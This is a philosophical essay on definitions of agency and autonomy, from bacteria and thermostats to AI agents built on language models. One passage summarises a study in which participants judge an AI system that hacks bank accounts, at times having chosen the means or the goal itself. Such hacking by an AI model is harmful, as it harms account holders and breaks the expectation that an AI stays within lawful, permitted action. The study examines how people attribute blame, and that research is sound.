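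This removes the circularity in the word "guidance", but it doesn't explain why the mechanism that levels the tray counts as the waiter's guidance while the one that widens his pupils doesn't. Both mechanisms are inside him, so location can't be the difference. Buehler, in a paper for Minds Online, describes a macaque searching bushes for raspberries. It guides its visual attention from place to place until a bright object appears at the edge of its view and captures its attention. Both kinds of shift occur in the same animal, but it guides only the first kind.

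In his 2009 paper *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms*, Tyler Burge called the simplest kind of agency "primitive agency" and thought that some organisms have it without perceiving or representing anything. In his view, an organism acts when its behaviour is functional and coordinated and comes from the central capacities of the whole individual, rather than only from one of its subsystems. A paramecium, a single-celled organism covered in tiny hairs, swims by beating the hairs in a coordinated way, and Burge counted this as action. By the same standard, the widening of a pupil is not action, because it comes only from a subsystem.

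How much of the organism has to take part is a matter of judgement, since a spider's walking also relies on local reflexes in its legs. But Burge's answer does better on the circularity test than Frankfurt's wording, because it refers to an individual organism rather than an agent. It still needs an account of what makes something an individual.

### Three conditions and a bacterium

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde object that most definitions of an agent in AI and robotics rely on the terms "perception", "action" and "goal", which are no clearer than "agent", and that a definition of agency should not presuppose action. They start from a rough description of an agent as a system that does something by itself according to certain goals or norms, and draw three conditions for agency from it.

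Individuality requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A table, a lamp, a pen and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If agents were like that, each would need an observer to pick it out, and that observer, also an agent, would need another observer.

Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the active source of what passes between it and its environment. It might seem enough to ask where the energy comes from, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. Statistics about which side influences the other don't settle it either, because a woman diving off a cliff and a woman falling off it are physically almost alike after the first moment. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker requirement. They write *S* for the agent's state, *E* for the environment's, and *Q* for the conditions under which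 the two affect each other:

- d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* is one of the conditions in *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side's state changes in a way that depends on both. The third holds only during some interval *T*, when the agent's own state changes one of the conditions. The diver's muscles take her from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls her down. An agent can change conditions in this way repeatedly and systematically, and the environment typically can't.

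Normativity requires the agent to regulate this exchange by norms that come from its own organisation. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity, but an agent can fail to get what it needs. Five cases show how the conditions work together:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
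| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism helps steer it towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is best read as showing whether the system is acting in the case described, since a person with a tremor is still an agent.

Chemical reactions inside the bacterium build and repair the membrane that holds them together, so its boundary doesn't depend on an observer. The reactions stop if conditions are wrong, so some surroundings are good or bad for it regardless of what an observer thinks. When it swims up a sugar gradient, it changes its surroundings depending on the state of its metabolism. *Transforming Agency* (2024), which restates the three conditions, calls this a widely accepted paradigm of agency.

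A candle flame doesn't qualify. It melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning, but it fails the second condition because it can't adjust how it does this when the wax runs low. The account could still apply to something that isn't alive, if it could maintain itself and regulate its exchanges in the same way.

### Settling what happens

In *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, Steward (2012) starts instead from how people recognise agents. Developmental psychologists have found that infants as young as three months treat some things very differently from others. Steward calls the assumptions behind this the "agency scheme". We think of an agent as something that moves itself, has a subjective point of view, can want things and try to get them, controls its body, and is a "he" or a "she".

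Steward thinks the scheme also credits agents with a two-way power, the power to do something or not to do it at the time of acting. However strong a person's desires and however firm her decision, she still has to act, and her acting settles what her body does. If the past and the laws of nature had already settled it, she would have nothing left to settle, so Steward thinks there could be no agents in a deterministic world.

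Steward argues that animals can act even when driven by instinct, because acting requires only the power not to make the exact movements they make. A bored cat that spots a mouse in the grass perhaps can't help stalking it, but it can still take one route or another, go faster or slower, and crouch here or there. Similarly, an addict who can't help looking for a drink can still choose which cupboard to try first.

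Steward also argues that the causal theory assumes what it is meant to explain. According to the theory, mental states cause bodily movements, but only some things that move have bodies in the relevant sense. Clocks and mobile phones don't, and she suspects that to think of something as having a body just is to think of it as an agent. A causal theorist can probably avoid this objection by referring to the movements of an organism's limbs instead. Steward makes a related point that there can't be a desire without someone who desires. This is harder to avoid, though it may show only that desires are states of something.

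Steward's positive account rests on how people think about agency, and they might be wrong. She answers that people probably have the agency scheme because it is useful, and that it is probably useful because animate things really do work differently from inanimate ones. This answer supports a difference between cats and clocks, but it gives much less support to the claim that earlier events don't settle what a cat does. The scheme would be just as useful if earlier events did settle it but were too complicated for anyone to follow.

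Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, distinguish acting from being moved without rejecting determinism. A rip current carries one swimmer away from the shore, and another swims out to escape some noisy children. Only the second swimmer moves away because her own wants direct her muscles. *E. coli* bacteria control the flagella that propel them, whereas a rock falling down a well controls no part of itself. On this account, agency comes in degrees, depending on how many levels of control a thing contains.

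### O'Brien's bee and computer

O'Brien draws the line higher, but around a narrower category, that of intentional agents. Their behaviour is purposeful, and states that are about things, such as beliefs and desires, guide and explain it. A bee that flies to nectar because it has detected nectar may meet these conditions. But O'Brien asks us to suppose that the bee would keep trying to reach the nectar despite abundant evidence of a barrier it can't get past. (Real bees may do better.)

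O'Brien's bee lacks flexibility, because detecting nectar triggers its flight directly. To be flexible, it would have to revise its information when it learned something new. It would also need desires, which could lose their force when it found that it couldn't satisfy them.

O'Brien thinks even this isn't enough, because an intentional agent must have some causal independence from the desires it was given. If biology or a designer supplies a creature's desires, and only its surroundings can switch them off, then causes seem to operate in the creature without it originating anything.

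The next example is a computer with a desire-like state that its designer gave it. In certain circumstances, the computer has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing this state and a 20 per cent chance of being moved by it to act. Neither the designer nor the surroundings determine the result, but it doesn't follow that the computer controls anything. O'Brien adds that an intentional agent must itself be able to control its behaviour.

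None of this requires recognising reasons as reasons or choosing between options, so both the cat and the child with the apple can qualify as agents. The two may share a first-person perspective. There is something it is like to be each of them, and how things strike them, as delicious or threatening, helps guide what they do. O'Brien proposes this only tentatively, since there might be artificial agents that feel nothing.

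These conditions are meant to be necessary for intentional agency, not to define agency in general, so a paramecium that fails them could still be an agent in Burge's sense.

### The causal definition

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted a test that researchers could apply to AI systems. They define agents as systems that would change their policy, roughly their rule for choosing what to do, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water well, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

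Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

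In the formal version, each variable has a partner that represents the mechanism behind it. For the mouse's choice, the partner represents the mouse's rule for choosing. An experimenter changes the mechanisms that govern the ice and the cheese, and checks whether the rule changes in response. The experimenter can do this by putting the mouse back on the ice many times under the new conditions and seeing whether its habit changes, so we can use "knows" without assuming a mind that we would have to explain separately.

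A thermostat fails this test. Suppose one switches a heater on whenever the room is below 20 degrees. If the room falls to 17, the heater warms it again, and if someone opens a window, the heater stays on for longer. Then an engineer alters the heater so that it cools the room. At 17 degrees the thermostat switches it on, and when the room falls to 15, the thermostat leaves it on. The thermostat follows the same rule as before even though this now makes the room colder, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would soon turn the heater off.

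If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a thermostat with the opposite rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but that the thermostat alone isn't. They make a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a reward. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the resulting policy generally doesn't once it is frozen after training.

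The verdict on the thermostat alone seems right. The verdict on the larger system is less informative, because that system includes the designers, who are agents anyway. A spade and its maker would also pass, since she would have shaped the blade differently for sand. In both cases it is the maker who adapts, rather than the product. Including the creation process is more informative when it contains no obvious agent, as in natural selection, but then it is doubtful that what adapts is an agent.

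### Too generous or too strict

The thermostat meets Frankfurt's condition for purposive behaviour, because it compensates for the open window and the window doesn't explain its ability to do so. Only his requirement that an agent do the guiding excludes it. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude it because its makers supply both its boundary and its norm. Steward would exclude it because it has no body. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on the causal definition and point out that the thermostat has no model of the consequences of its actions and can't adapt when those consequences change.

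This agreement is limited. Suppose engineers built a thermostat that tried the heater both ways, recorded the temperature and adopted whichever rule brought the room to 20 degrees. It would be an agent on the causal definition, because it would respond to the altered heater. It would not be one on the biological account, because it still wouldn't repair itself or have any stake in the temperature.

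Bacteria raise the opposite problem. If sugar stopped nourishing bacteria that swim towards it, a bacterium whose swimming depends on how its metabolism is going would stop climbing the gradient. One whose swimming depends only on a receptor that detects sugar would keep climbing until it starved. This second bacterium fails the causal test in much the way the thermostat does, although natural selection might in time change its descendants. Yet it is hard to believe that such a small difference in how swimming is controlled separates an agent from something that merely moves.

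Perhaps the causal definition is too strict here. No creature adapts to every change in what its actions do, and people are slow to adapt to some, so anyone applying the test must also decide which changes matter. The biological account looks too strict in other cases. A honeybee that stings a bear to defend its hive usually dies from doing so, but its failure to sustain itself is an odd reason to deny that it acted. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that norms needn't concern survival directly, since they also allow for norms that belong to self-sustaining psychological or cultural forms of life, though this reply fits a hunger striker better than a bee.

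O'Brien worries that we couldn't say much of interest about everything in a very wide category. The worry has some force, but biologists find "animal" useful even though it covers both sponges and gorillas. A wide category of minimal agents and a narrower one of intentional agents can both be useful, as long as nobody treats evidence that something is a minimal agent as evidence that it is an intentional one.

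### Whether agency depends on who is looking

Daniel Dennett held that we treat something as an agent when it is useful to predict its behaviour by assuming it has beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance, and distinguished it from predicting a thing by its physical properties or its design. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025) takes up his puzzle about rocks and thermostats and argues that something is an agent only relative to a frame of reference, which somebody has to choose arbitrarily.

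"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" takes four conditions for agency, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argues that whether a system meets each one depends on a choice of reference frame. An agent needs a boundary, but Niels Bohr noticed that a man's stick can count as part of him or of his surroundings, depending on what he is doing. An agent must be the source of its actions, but on the causal definition, whether it is the source depends on which variables the modeller includes. It must have a goal, but we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. It must also adapt, but a program that always gives the same output for the same input adapts only if adapting means varying its output with its input, rather than changing the rule that connects them.

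Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of a perspective and not of the system. Abel and colleagues could accept that, but a better reply is that choosing a definition doesn't make the thing defined depend on us. Astronomers chose in 2006 to define "planet" so that Pluto no longer counted, but they didn't decide whether Pluto has cleared other bodies from its orbit. Similarly, the program's output varies and its rule doesn't, and both are facts about the program. We have to decide whether "adapts" means a change in output or a change in rule, but after that, whether the program adapts depends only on the program.

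Some of the other choices aren't arbitrary either. The man is an agent with or without the stick, and a bacterium builds and repairs its membrane, which is a reason to draw its boundary there. Nobody has a comparable reason to say the rock wants to convince people, because it would do the same things if there were no people.

The objection works better against the formal version of the causal definition. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out that modellers can draw essentially the same causal model with or without extra variables for mechanisms. The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent only when those variables are included, even though the system and the meaning of "agent" are the same in both cases. This way of detecting agency therefore depends on how the model is drawn, though agency itself may not, and its defenders need to say when a variable represents a mechanism.

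Kagan and colleagues have a milder version of the same problem. They sort systems into those that simply react, those that have a memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own activity, and they hold that only the last kind could be agents. Among their examples are on/off thermostats for the first kind and "bang-bang" thermostats for the second, but "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for a thermostat that switches fully on or off. The overlap doesn't change their conclusion that these thermostats aren't agents, because they exclude both kinds.

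If something were an agent only because somebody found it useful to take the intentional stance towards it, agency would presuppose an agent, because only an agent can find something useful. This would start the same regress as an individual that needs an observer. Dennett can avoid the regress by requiring only that the stance would be useful to anyone who took it, just as a stone in an empty desert is visible even though nobody sees it. But then something is an agent because its behaviour has a pattern that would make such predictions succeed, and that pattern exists whether or not anyone observes it.

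### Whether autonomy comes back

Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. O'Brien requires an agent to be independent of given desires. A defender of self-government might object that both reject autonomy as a requirement for agency but still include a form of it in their accounts.

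Barandiaran and colleagues take the term "autonomous" from the biologist Francisco Varela and apply it to any system that produces and maintains itself, and thereby sets the conditions it has to meet to continue. A person can have this biological autonomy without personal autonomy. Hanna, the sect's recruiter, and an addict who hates her craving both digest food and heal from cuts as well as a woman who governs herself. A bacterium can fail to find sugar, but the distinction between authorised and unauthorised motives doesn't apply to it.

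The two kinds of autonomy also relate differently to agency. According to the argument from non-autonomous action, personal autonomy presupposes agency. According to the biological account, agency presupposes biological autonomy, because a self-maintaining system must exist before it can regulate anything. These claims could both be true without contradiction or circularity, since they concern different kinds of autonomy.

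Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. This development doesn't show that personal autonomy is an advanced form of biological autonomy, because one thing can develop from another without being a form of it, as writing developed partly from marks for counting goods. It also isn't obvious that minimal agency requires biological autonomy. Babcock and McShea count a bacterium as an agent because of how it controls its parts, while others who study the same bacterium appeal to self-maintenance.

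"Autonomy" has another meaning in AI research. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, finding one's own way to a given goal, from autonomy in ends, generating one's own goals. Their account of agency requires only autonomy in means. Hanna has a great deal of this when she changes her pitch at the bus station, although the elders still govern her.

O'Brien's independence condition doesn't require self-government. It concerns what causes a desire to be suppressed, and a creature can meet it without any view about whether the desire ought to move it. The computer with the 80 per cent chance meets it, and nobody would say that the computer governs itself. The condition does come closer to self-government, since a creature that can hold back a desire seems to have taken a step towards governing it, but O'Brien introduced it to describe agents that fall short of autonomy.

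The condition may nevertheless exclude the cat, which O'Brien thinks plausibly meets it. As O'Brien describes the scene, the cat sees the dog, and fear stops the hunt directly. The cat's surroundings seem to have suppressed one biologically given desire by arousing another, which is what the condition was meant to rule out. O'Brien could credit the cat with a further power to hold back that it doesn't use here. If that power is only an element of chance, it gives the cat no more control than the computer has. If it is the power to stand back from a desire and decide whether to act on it, it is close to self-government, and O'Brien has already said that the cat can't do this. It seems better to weaken the condition and require only that a creature's desires can compete and yield to what it learns. That would include the cat but still exclude the bee that keeps flying at the barrier.

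## Definitions of AI agents that include autonomy and planning

AI companies and researchers apply the word "agent" to many kinds of system, from programs that answer a single prompt to those that work through a long task. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. They quote OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic's description of them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both descriptions mention independence. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that philosophers mean something different by "agency". But if the companies' descriptions are true of agents in general, agency includes some kind of self-direction.

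### Running without supervision

The independence in these descriptions is mostly operational autonomy, or running without human involvement. A program that copies a company's files every night has a lot of it, since it may run for years without anyone watching. But the program doesn't govern itself, because it has no motives that could carry its own authority. Farah, a trainee surgeon, chose surgery after long thought and accepts close supervision because she wants to learn, so she governs herself on most accounts of personal autonomy. Yet she has hardly any operational autonomy in the operating theatre, where a senior surgeon approves every cut.

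Operating without help is also different from being free of anyone's authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous only if nobody retains authority over what it does, and treats operational self-sufficiency as a behavior any agent may show. A lighthouse keeper might work alone for months without needing help, but his employer could still recall him.

Engineers often divide operational autonomy into levels, as the Society of Automotive Engineers does for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

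- Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises reports.
- Collaborator: they share the work, and the user can edit the agent's plan or take over.
- Consultant: the agent plans and does the work, but asks the user which topics to explore.
- Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
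- Observer: the user can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, because the model, its tools and the computer it works on are the same at every level of autonomy.

They also define agency separately, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where an "intention" is whatever prompts an action. To show the difference, they compare two agents. One can use only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and does large numbers of calculations without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The other has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback, so it has higher agency and lower autonomy.

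The comparison shows that agency and autonomy can vary in opposite directions. It doesn't show that something could be an agent with no autonomy, because both agents have some. It also measures agency by the number of tools, which affects how much an agent can do rather than whether it can act. For example, a prisoner in an empty cell can do less than his guard but is just as much an agent.

Feng and colleagues also propose a test of autonomy. An evaluator runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and, if it falls short of a chosen success rate, has a user give it increasing help until it succeeds. An agent that succeeds alone gets the highest level. The test seems to measure how much help an agent needs, which is a matter of capability, but they define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without a user. A very capable agent that had to consult its user before every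 step might need no help and still have little autonomy.

Usage data support their claim that autonomy doesn't depend on capability alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and treats autonomy as a product of the model, the user and the product's design. By default, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users to approve each action. New users let it run without approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users who have reached 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they still supervise it. Changing the approval setting changes how autonomously the program runs, but hardly affects whether it is an agent. Anthropic also remarks that stopping to ask a question is in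 a sense a form of agency, although the program limits its own autonomy by doing so.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, use "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, because autonomy is the only component of agency that they vary. Their participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. With "low" agency, the system follows a user's instruction to make money by hacking. With "medium" agency, the user asks only for money and the system chooses to hack. With "high" agency, the system chooses the goal as well. Participants rated the system's causal role at 62, 80 and 78 respectively on a scale from 0 to 100, so their ratings depended on who chose the means but apparently not on who chose the goal. In another experiment, a person hacks the accounts on an AI system's instructions. Carro and Lagnado call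 this "low human agency", but the person is plainly an agent. Their scale measures how much an agent decides for itself, so something low on the scale can still clearly be an agent.

### Autonomy and planning as parts of agency

Other researchers treat autonomy as part of agency. *Active Inference* (2026) traces this to Wooldridge and Jennings, whose "weak" definition of an agent emphasised autonomy and goal-directedness. The paper criticises the way levels of autonomy have become shorthand for agency.

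Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and identifies four "core constitutive properties" of AI agency. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes five dimensions, and a system can score high or low on each. Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, lists seven capacities.

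| Account | Components of agency | What disqualifies a system |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Pursuing no goal, or being unable to influence an environment |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, intentionality | Lacking even minimal goal-directedness |
| Chai and Railton | Representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, autonomy | No single missing capacity |

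Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy on a scale from a system that can act only as its principal (whoever it works for) dictates to one that needs no oversight. They treat planning as part of goal complexity, because pursuing a complex goal requires breaking it into smaller ones and putting them in order.

The four properties are probably not all constitutive in the strict sense. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that autonomy is a key property of all seven definitions, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's definition requires only perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. They also describe agents as acting "across multiple domains", yet they call AlphaGo, which plays only Go, a specialised AI agent. They say outright that a thing without goals or influence is not an agent, but they don't say this about a thing without autonomy. They aim to help people govern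 AI systems, and for that it is useful to know how autonomous and how general an agent is, whether or not these properties make it an agent.

Dung calls a system minimally goal-directed if it seeks out or maintains certain states in many situations, in a way that we can usefully predict by attributing goals to it. Bacteria are minimally goal-directed, but pocket calculators aren't. Autonomy is the ability to function without intentional outside intervention, and a high degree of it also requires learning. Planning requires the system to have learned that some outcomes are valuable as means to others.

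On this account, anything with minimal goal-directedness is an agent to some degree, and nothing without it can score above zero on any other dimension. It follows that only agents can have autonomy or planning. This makes sense for planning, since a plan serves a goal. Whether it makes sense for autonomy depends on what the word means. Dung concedes that a robot choosing its movements at random could, strictly speaking, behave autonomously without goals, but argues that real independence requires goals of one's own. If we mean only operational autonomy, the random robot has autonomy without being an agent.

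In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give planning a larger role by defining AI agents as software that can create "context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". A route-finder that used live traffic reports would seem to qualify, even if it only printed its routes. They also rank systems on a single scale of how "autonomous (or agentic)" they are, from a model whose output the program merely prints to one that writes and runs new code.

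Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI agents have genuine agency, because these systems are not known to have the kind of mental states that philosophers discuss. They cite Frankfurt, Bratman and Velleman on what these systems seem to lack. On the standard theory, having no beliefs or desires would be a reason to deny that something is an agent. But Frankfurt and Bratman both allow for agents without second-order volitions or plans, so lacking these would not be a reason to deny agency.

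### A robot vacuum cleaner

Chai and Railton describe a "smart" vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by wandering at random. From time to time it sets off to check how dusty the floor is and turns itself on or off accordingly. They don't score it on each capacity, but their description suggests roughly these scores.

| Capacity | What the capacity involves | What the vacuum cleaner does | Score |
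|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Representing its surroundings, its own state and its possible behaviours | Maps the room and detects dust | Medium |
| Goal-directedness | Having goals and using its resources to reach them | Uses its power to keep the floor clean, a goal its makers gave it | Low |
| Expectation | Assigning expected values to possible behaviours | Can manage with a fixed dust threshold | None |
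| Decision-making | Selecting and starting behaviour by expected value or another criterion | Starts and stops according to the dust level | Low |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time | Makes regular checks, but need not work out a route in advance | None or low |
| Learning | Comparing what happens with what it expected, and revising its expectations | Builds up its map | Low |
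| Autonomy | Exercising the other six capacities more or less independently | Cleans while its owner is out | High |

A more sophisticated model that compared possible routes before setting off would score higher on expectation and planning.

Chai and Railton use the machine as an example of a system with a low profile overall, yet its highest score is for autonomy. This is unsurprising because a machine is easier to leave unattended when it has little to decide. A high autonomy score is therefore weak evidence of how much agency a system has in other respects.

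Suppose the owner changes a setting so that the machine needs her permission, given by phone, before each clean. It still maps the room, measures the dust and works out when the floor needs cleaning. It has less operational autonomy, but it is hard to see why it would be any less an agent. Now suppose she switches off its controls and steers it with a joystick. It no longer selects or starts any of its movements, so they are no longer its actions, if they ever were.

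### Whether autonomy is part of agency or describes how an agent acts

Chai and Railton's paper supports both answers. In the main text, they say that all seven capacities form a "functional kind", meaning that the capacities work together to let a system do things such as pursue a goal over time. But in a note, they say that the first six help identify which systems have some degree of agency, and they leave out autonomy.

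The definition of autonomy supports the note. The vacuum cleaner's autonomy consists in detecting dust and learning its map without outside control, and isn't a further thing it does. Similarly, a learner is driving even though an instructor beside her has a second brake pedal. After she passes her test, she can drive alone, but "alone" only describes how she drives.

If the first six capacities are enough for some degree of agency, we have to explain agency before autonomy, because we can't say what it is to exercise those capacities independently until we understand them. But this doesn't show that agency is unexplained. The six capacities belong to a system, and we can describe most of them without mentioning an agent. Planning is an exception, because Chai and Railton define it by "sequences of actions", but they could write "behaviours" instead, as they do elsewhere in the list.

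A defender of autonomy can argue from the joystick example that a machine fully controlled by someone else doesn't select or initiate its behaviour, so it lacks decision-making as well as autonomy. The other six capacities therefore seem to require some independence, and an agent must have it. Barandiaran and colleagues likewise require an agent to be an active source.

This is right, but it concerns independence from being moved, not independence from supervision. The senior surgeon can stop Farah at any moment, but Farah makes the cuts. If he gripped her hand and moved the scalpel himself, she would not be making them. Scales of operational autonomy tend to obscure this difference because they put remote control and close supervision near the same end. An agent needs some independence from being moved, but it can have that with very low operational autonomy.

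Agency and autonomy are easily conflated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, say that in AI, agency is best understood as "the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control". The first half of this is already the ordinary definition of agency. They could reply that AI researchers often call any output that affects an environment an action, and that independence distinguishes an agent's actions from mere outputs. This would explain why the machine under joystick control isn't acting, but not why the machine that has to ask permission should be any less an agent.

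By Chai and Railton's own account, an agent doesn't have to be able to plan. They give the example of a sponge larva, which can't plan but swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to attach itself. They see little reason to deny that it is an agent, as long as we keep its limitations in mind.

### The cluster-concept reply

Someone might object that the capacities shouldn't be tested one at a time. A cluster concept applies to anything that has enough of a set of features, and no single feature is required. "Game" is the standard example, since patience is a game without an opponent and some children's games have no winner. If "agent" is also a cluster concept, the sponge larva doesn't show that planning has no part in agency.

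Chai and Railton's approach suits this reply. They prefer not to seek canonical definitions, and they suggest that different types of agent may correspond to clusters in a space of many dimensions. Their list isn't arbitrary, because the capacities on it support one another. A system learns by acting and seeing the results, and what it learns improves its later decisions. Dung also thinks that no single dimension can do everything we want from a theory of agency, but can't use the reply in full, because Dung's account requires minimal goal-directedness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can't either, since they require both goals and influence.

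The reply shows that "planning is never part of what makes something an agent" doesn't follow from "some agents don't plan". It doesn't show that every feature on such a list helps to make something an agent. A list of features typical of restaurants might include serving meals and staying open in the evening, but only serving meals helps to make a place a restaurant. To find out which kind of feature autonomy is, we still have to consider cases such as the vacuum cleaner that asks permission.

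A cluster definition can classify clear cases, such as a grain of sand at one extreme and a healthy adult at the other. It can also support some comparisons. Dung says that one system has higher agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, a Waymo self-driving car has higher agency than AlphaGo, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it higher on all four of their properties. The rule doesn't rank the car against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, because the car scores higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

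Borderline cases are harder. Chai and Railton say that we don't think of a motion-sensitive light switch as having "much by way of agency", which leaves open whether it has any. Two people could agree on all seven of its scores and still disagree about whether it is an agent because they set different thresholds or weight the capacities differently, and more facts about the switch wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

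They might settle it by asking what they need the concept for. Dung allows that we can judge an account of agency by its usefulness without deciding whether it captures what agency really is. Regulators need to know how often a system acts without anyone checking, but they can measure autonomy without including it in the definition of an agent, and including it could hide a risk. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money on its own and another that can do so only if its user gives a simple approval. The first has more operational autonomy, but the two pose similar risks.

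## Whether current AI systems are agents

A charity takes bookings for its workshops through a website that a volunteer wrote fifteen years ago. One evening the manager asks an AI system to rewrite the site in a newer programming language without losing any bookings, and then goes home. By morning the new site is working.

The system is built around a language model, a program that its developers trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. The model only continues the text it is given. Ordinary software sends it the manager's request and a list of commands it can use, such as reading a file or running a test. When the model's continuation includes a command, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This happens several hundred times during the night. Whenever the text gets too long, the software has the model summarise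 it and continues from the summary. The model also writes a plan in a file of notes and revises it as the work goes on. The text begins with a statement that the model is Robin, a careful senior programmer.

If an agent rewrote the site, it isn't obvious which of these things it was.

### Candidates for the agent

| Candidate | What it is | How many there are |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The numbers that training fixed, stored in files | One, working for many customers at once |
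| Running instance | The model's processing of this particular text | One for each job |
| Assembled system | The running instance with its software, commands and notes | One for each job, or one for each customer if the notes carry over |
| Portrayed character | Robin | As many as the instructions describe |

If the presupposition claim is true, only something that is already an agent can plan, so we can't discover an agent by finding a plan and have to choose between these candidates first. The notes contain a plan, but so does a cookery book, and we would have to identify an agent and then show that the plan was its own. Someone who thinks that plans and endorsements constitute an agent can instead look for states that guide one another and count whatever they organise as the agent. But she too has to say which states belong together, since a plan in one job and a preference in another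 don't form a single point of view.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, describe the conditions for identifying an agent as "necessary preconditions of agency", but add that non-agents meet them too. This supports the presupposition claim less than it may seem to, because even if a plan must belong to something that lasts, that thing might be an agent only because it has the plan.

The trained model is a poor candidate for an agent. It doesn't change during the night, and while it works on the charity's site it is also drafting letters for thousands of other people. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros compare it with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims. Unlike him, the model works from thousands of unrelated sets of notes at once. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*,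 similarly attributes agency to particular implementations rather than to algorithms.

A running instance is at least tied to one job. But if an instance is a single call to the model, it lasts for a few lines of text and ends before anyone knows whether the command worked. Perrier and Bennett point out that with only one prompt and one response, we can hardly distinguish the supposed agent from the model, the user's prompt or the surroundings that the text describes. If an instance is the whole series of calls, the software joins them by storing text and sending it back to the model, so we also have to consider the assembled system.

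The notes are part of the system because they carry aims and decisions from one step to the next. The website is not, although the system reads and changes it too, because it is what those decisions are about. The boundary is still vague. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what the system is, since the model only transforms whatever text arrives and the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing.

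*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) discusses a 2023 experiment in which Park and colleagues used a language model to run the inhabitants of a simulated town called Smallville. Each inhabitant began as a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, was a pharmacist who loved his family. Park and colleagues compared the inhabitants to animated Disney characters and denied that they were genuine agents.

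Part of a character's description may be pure fiction. If the instructions said that Robin loved coffee, the text might mention coffee, but nothing in the system would try to get any. Another part may be true of the system. If the word "careful" in the instructions causes the system to run more tests, the system is careful in that respect. We don't need to count Robin as an agent in addition to the system in either case.

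### Identity from one step to the next

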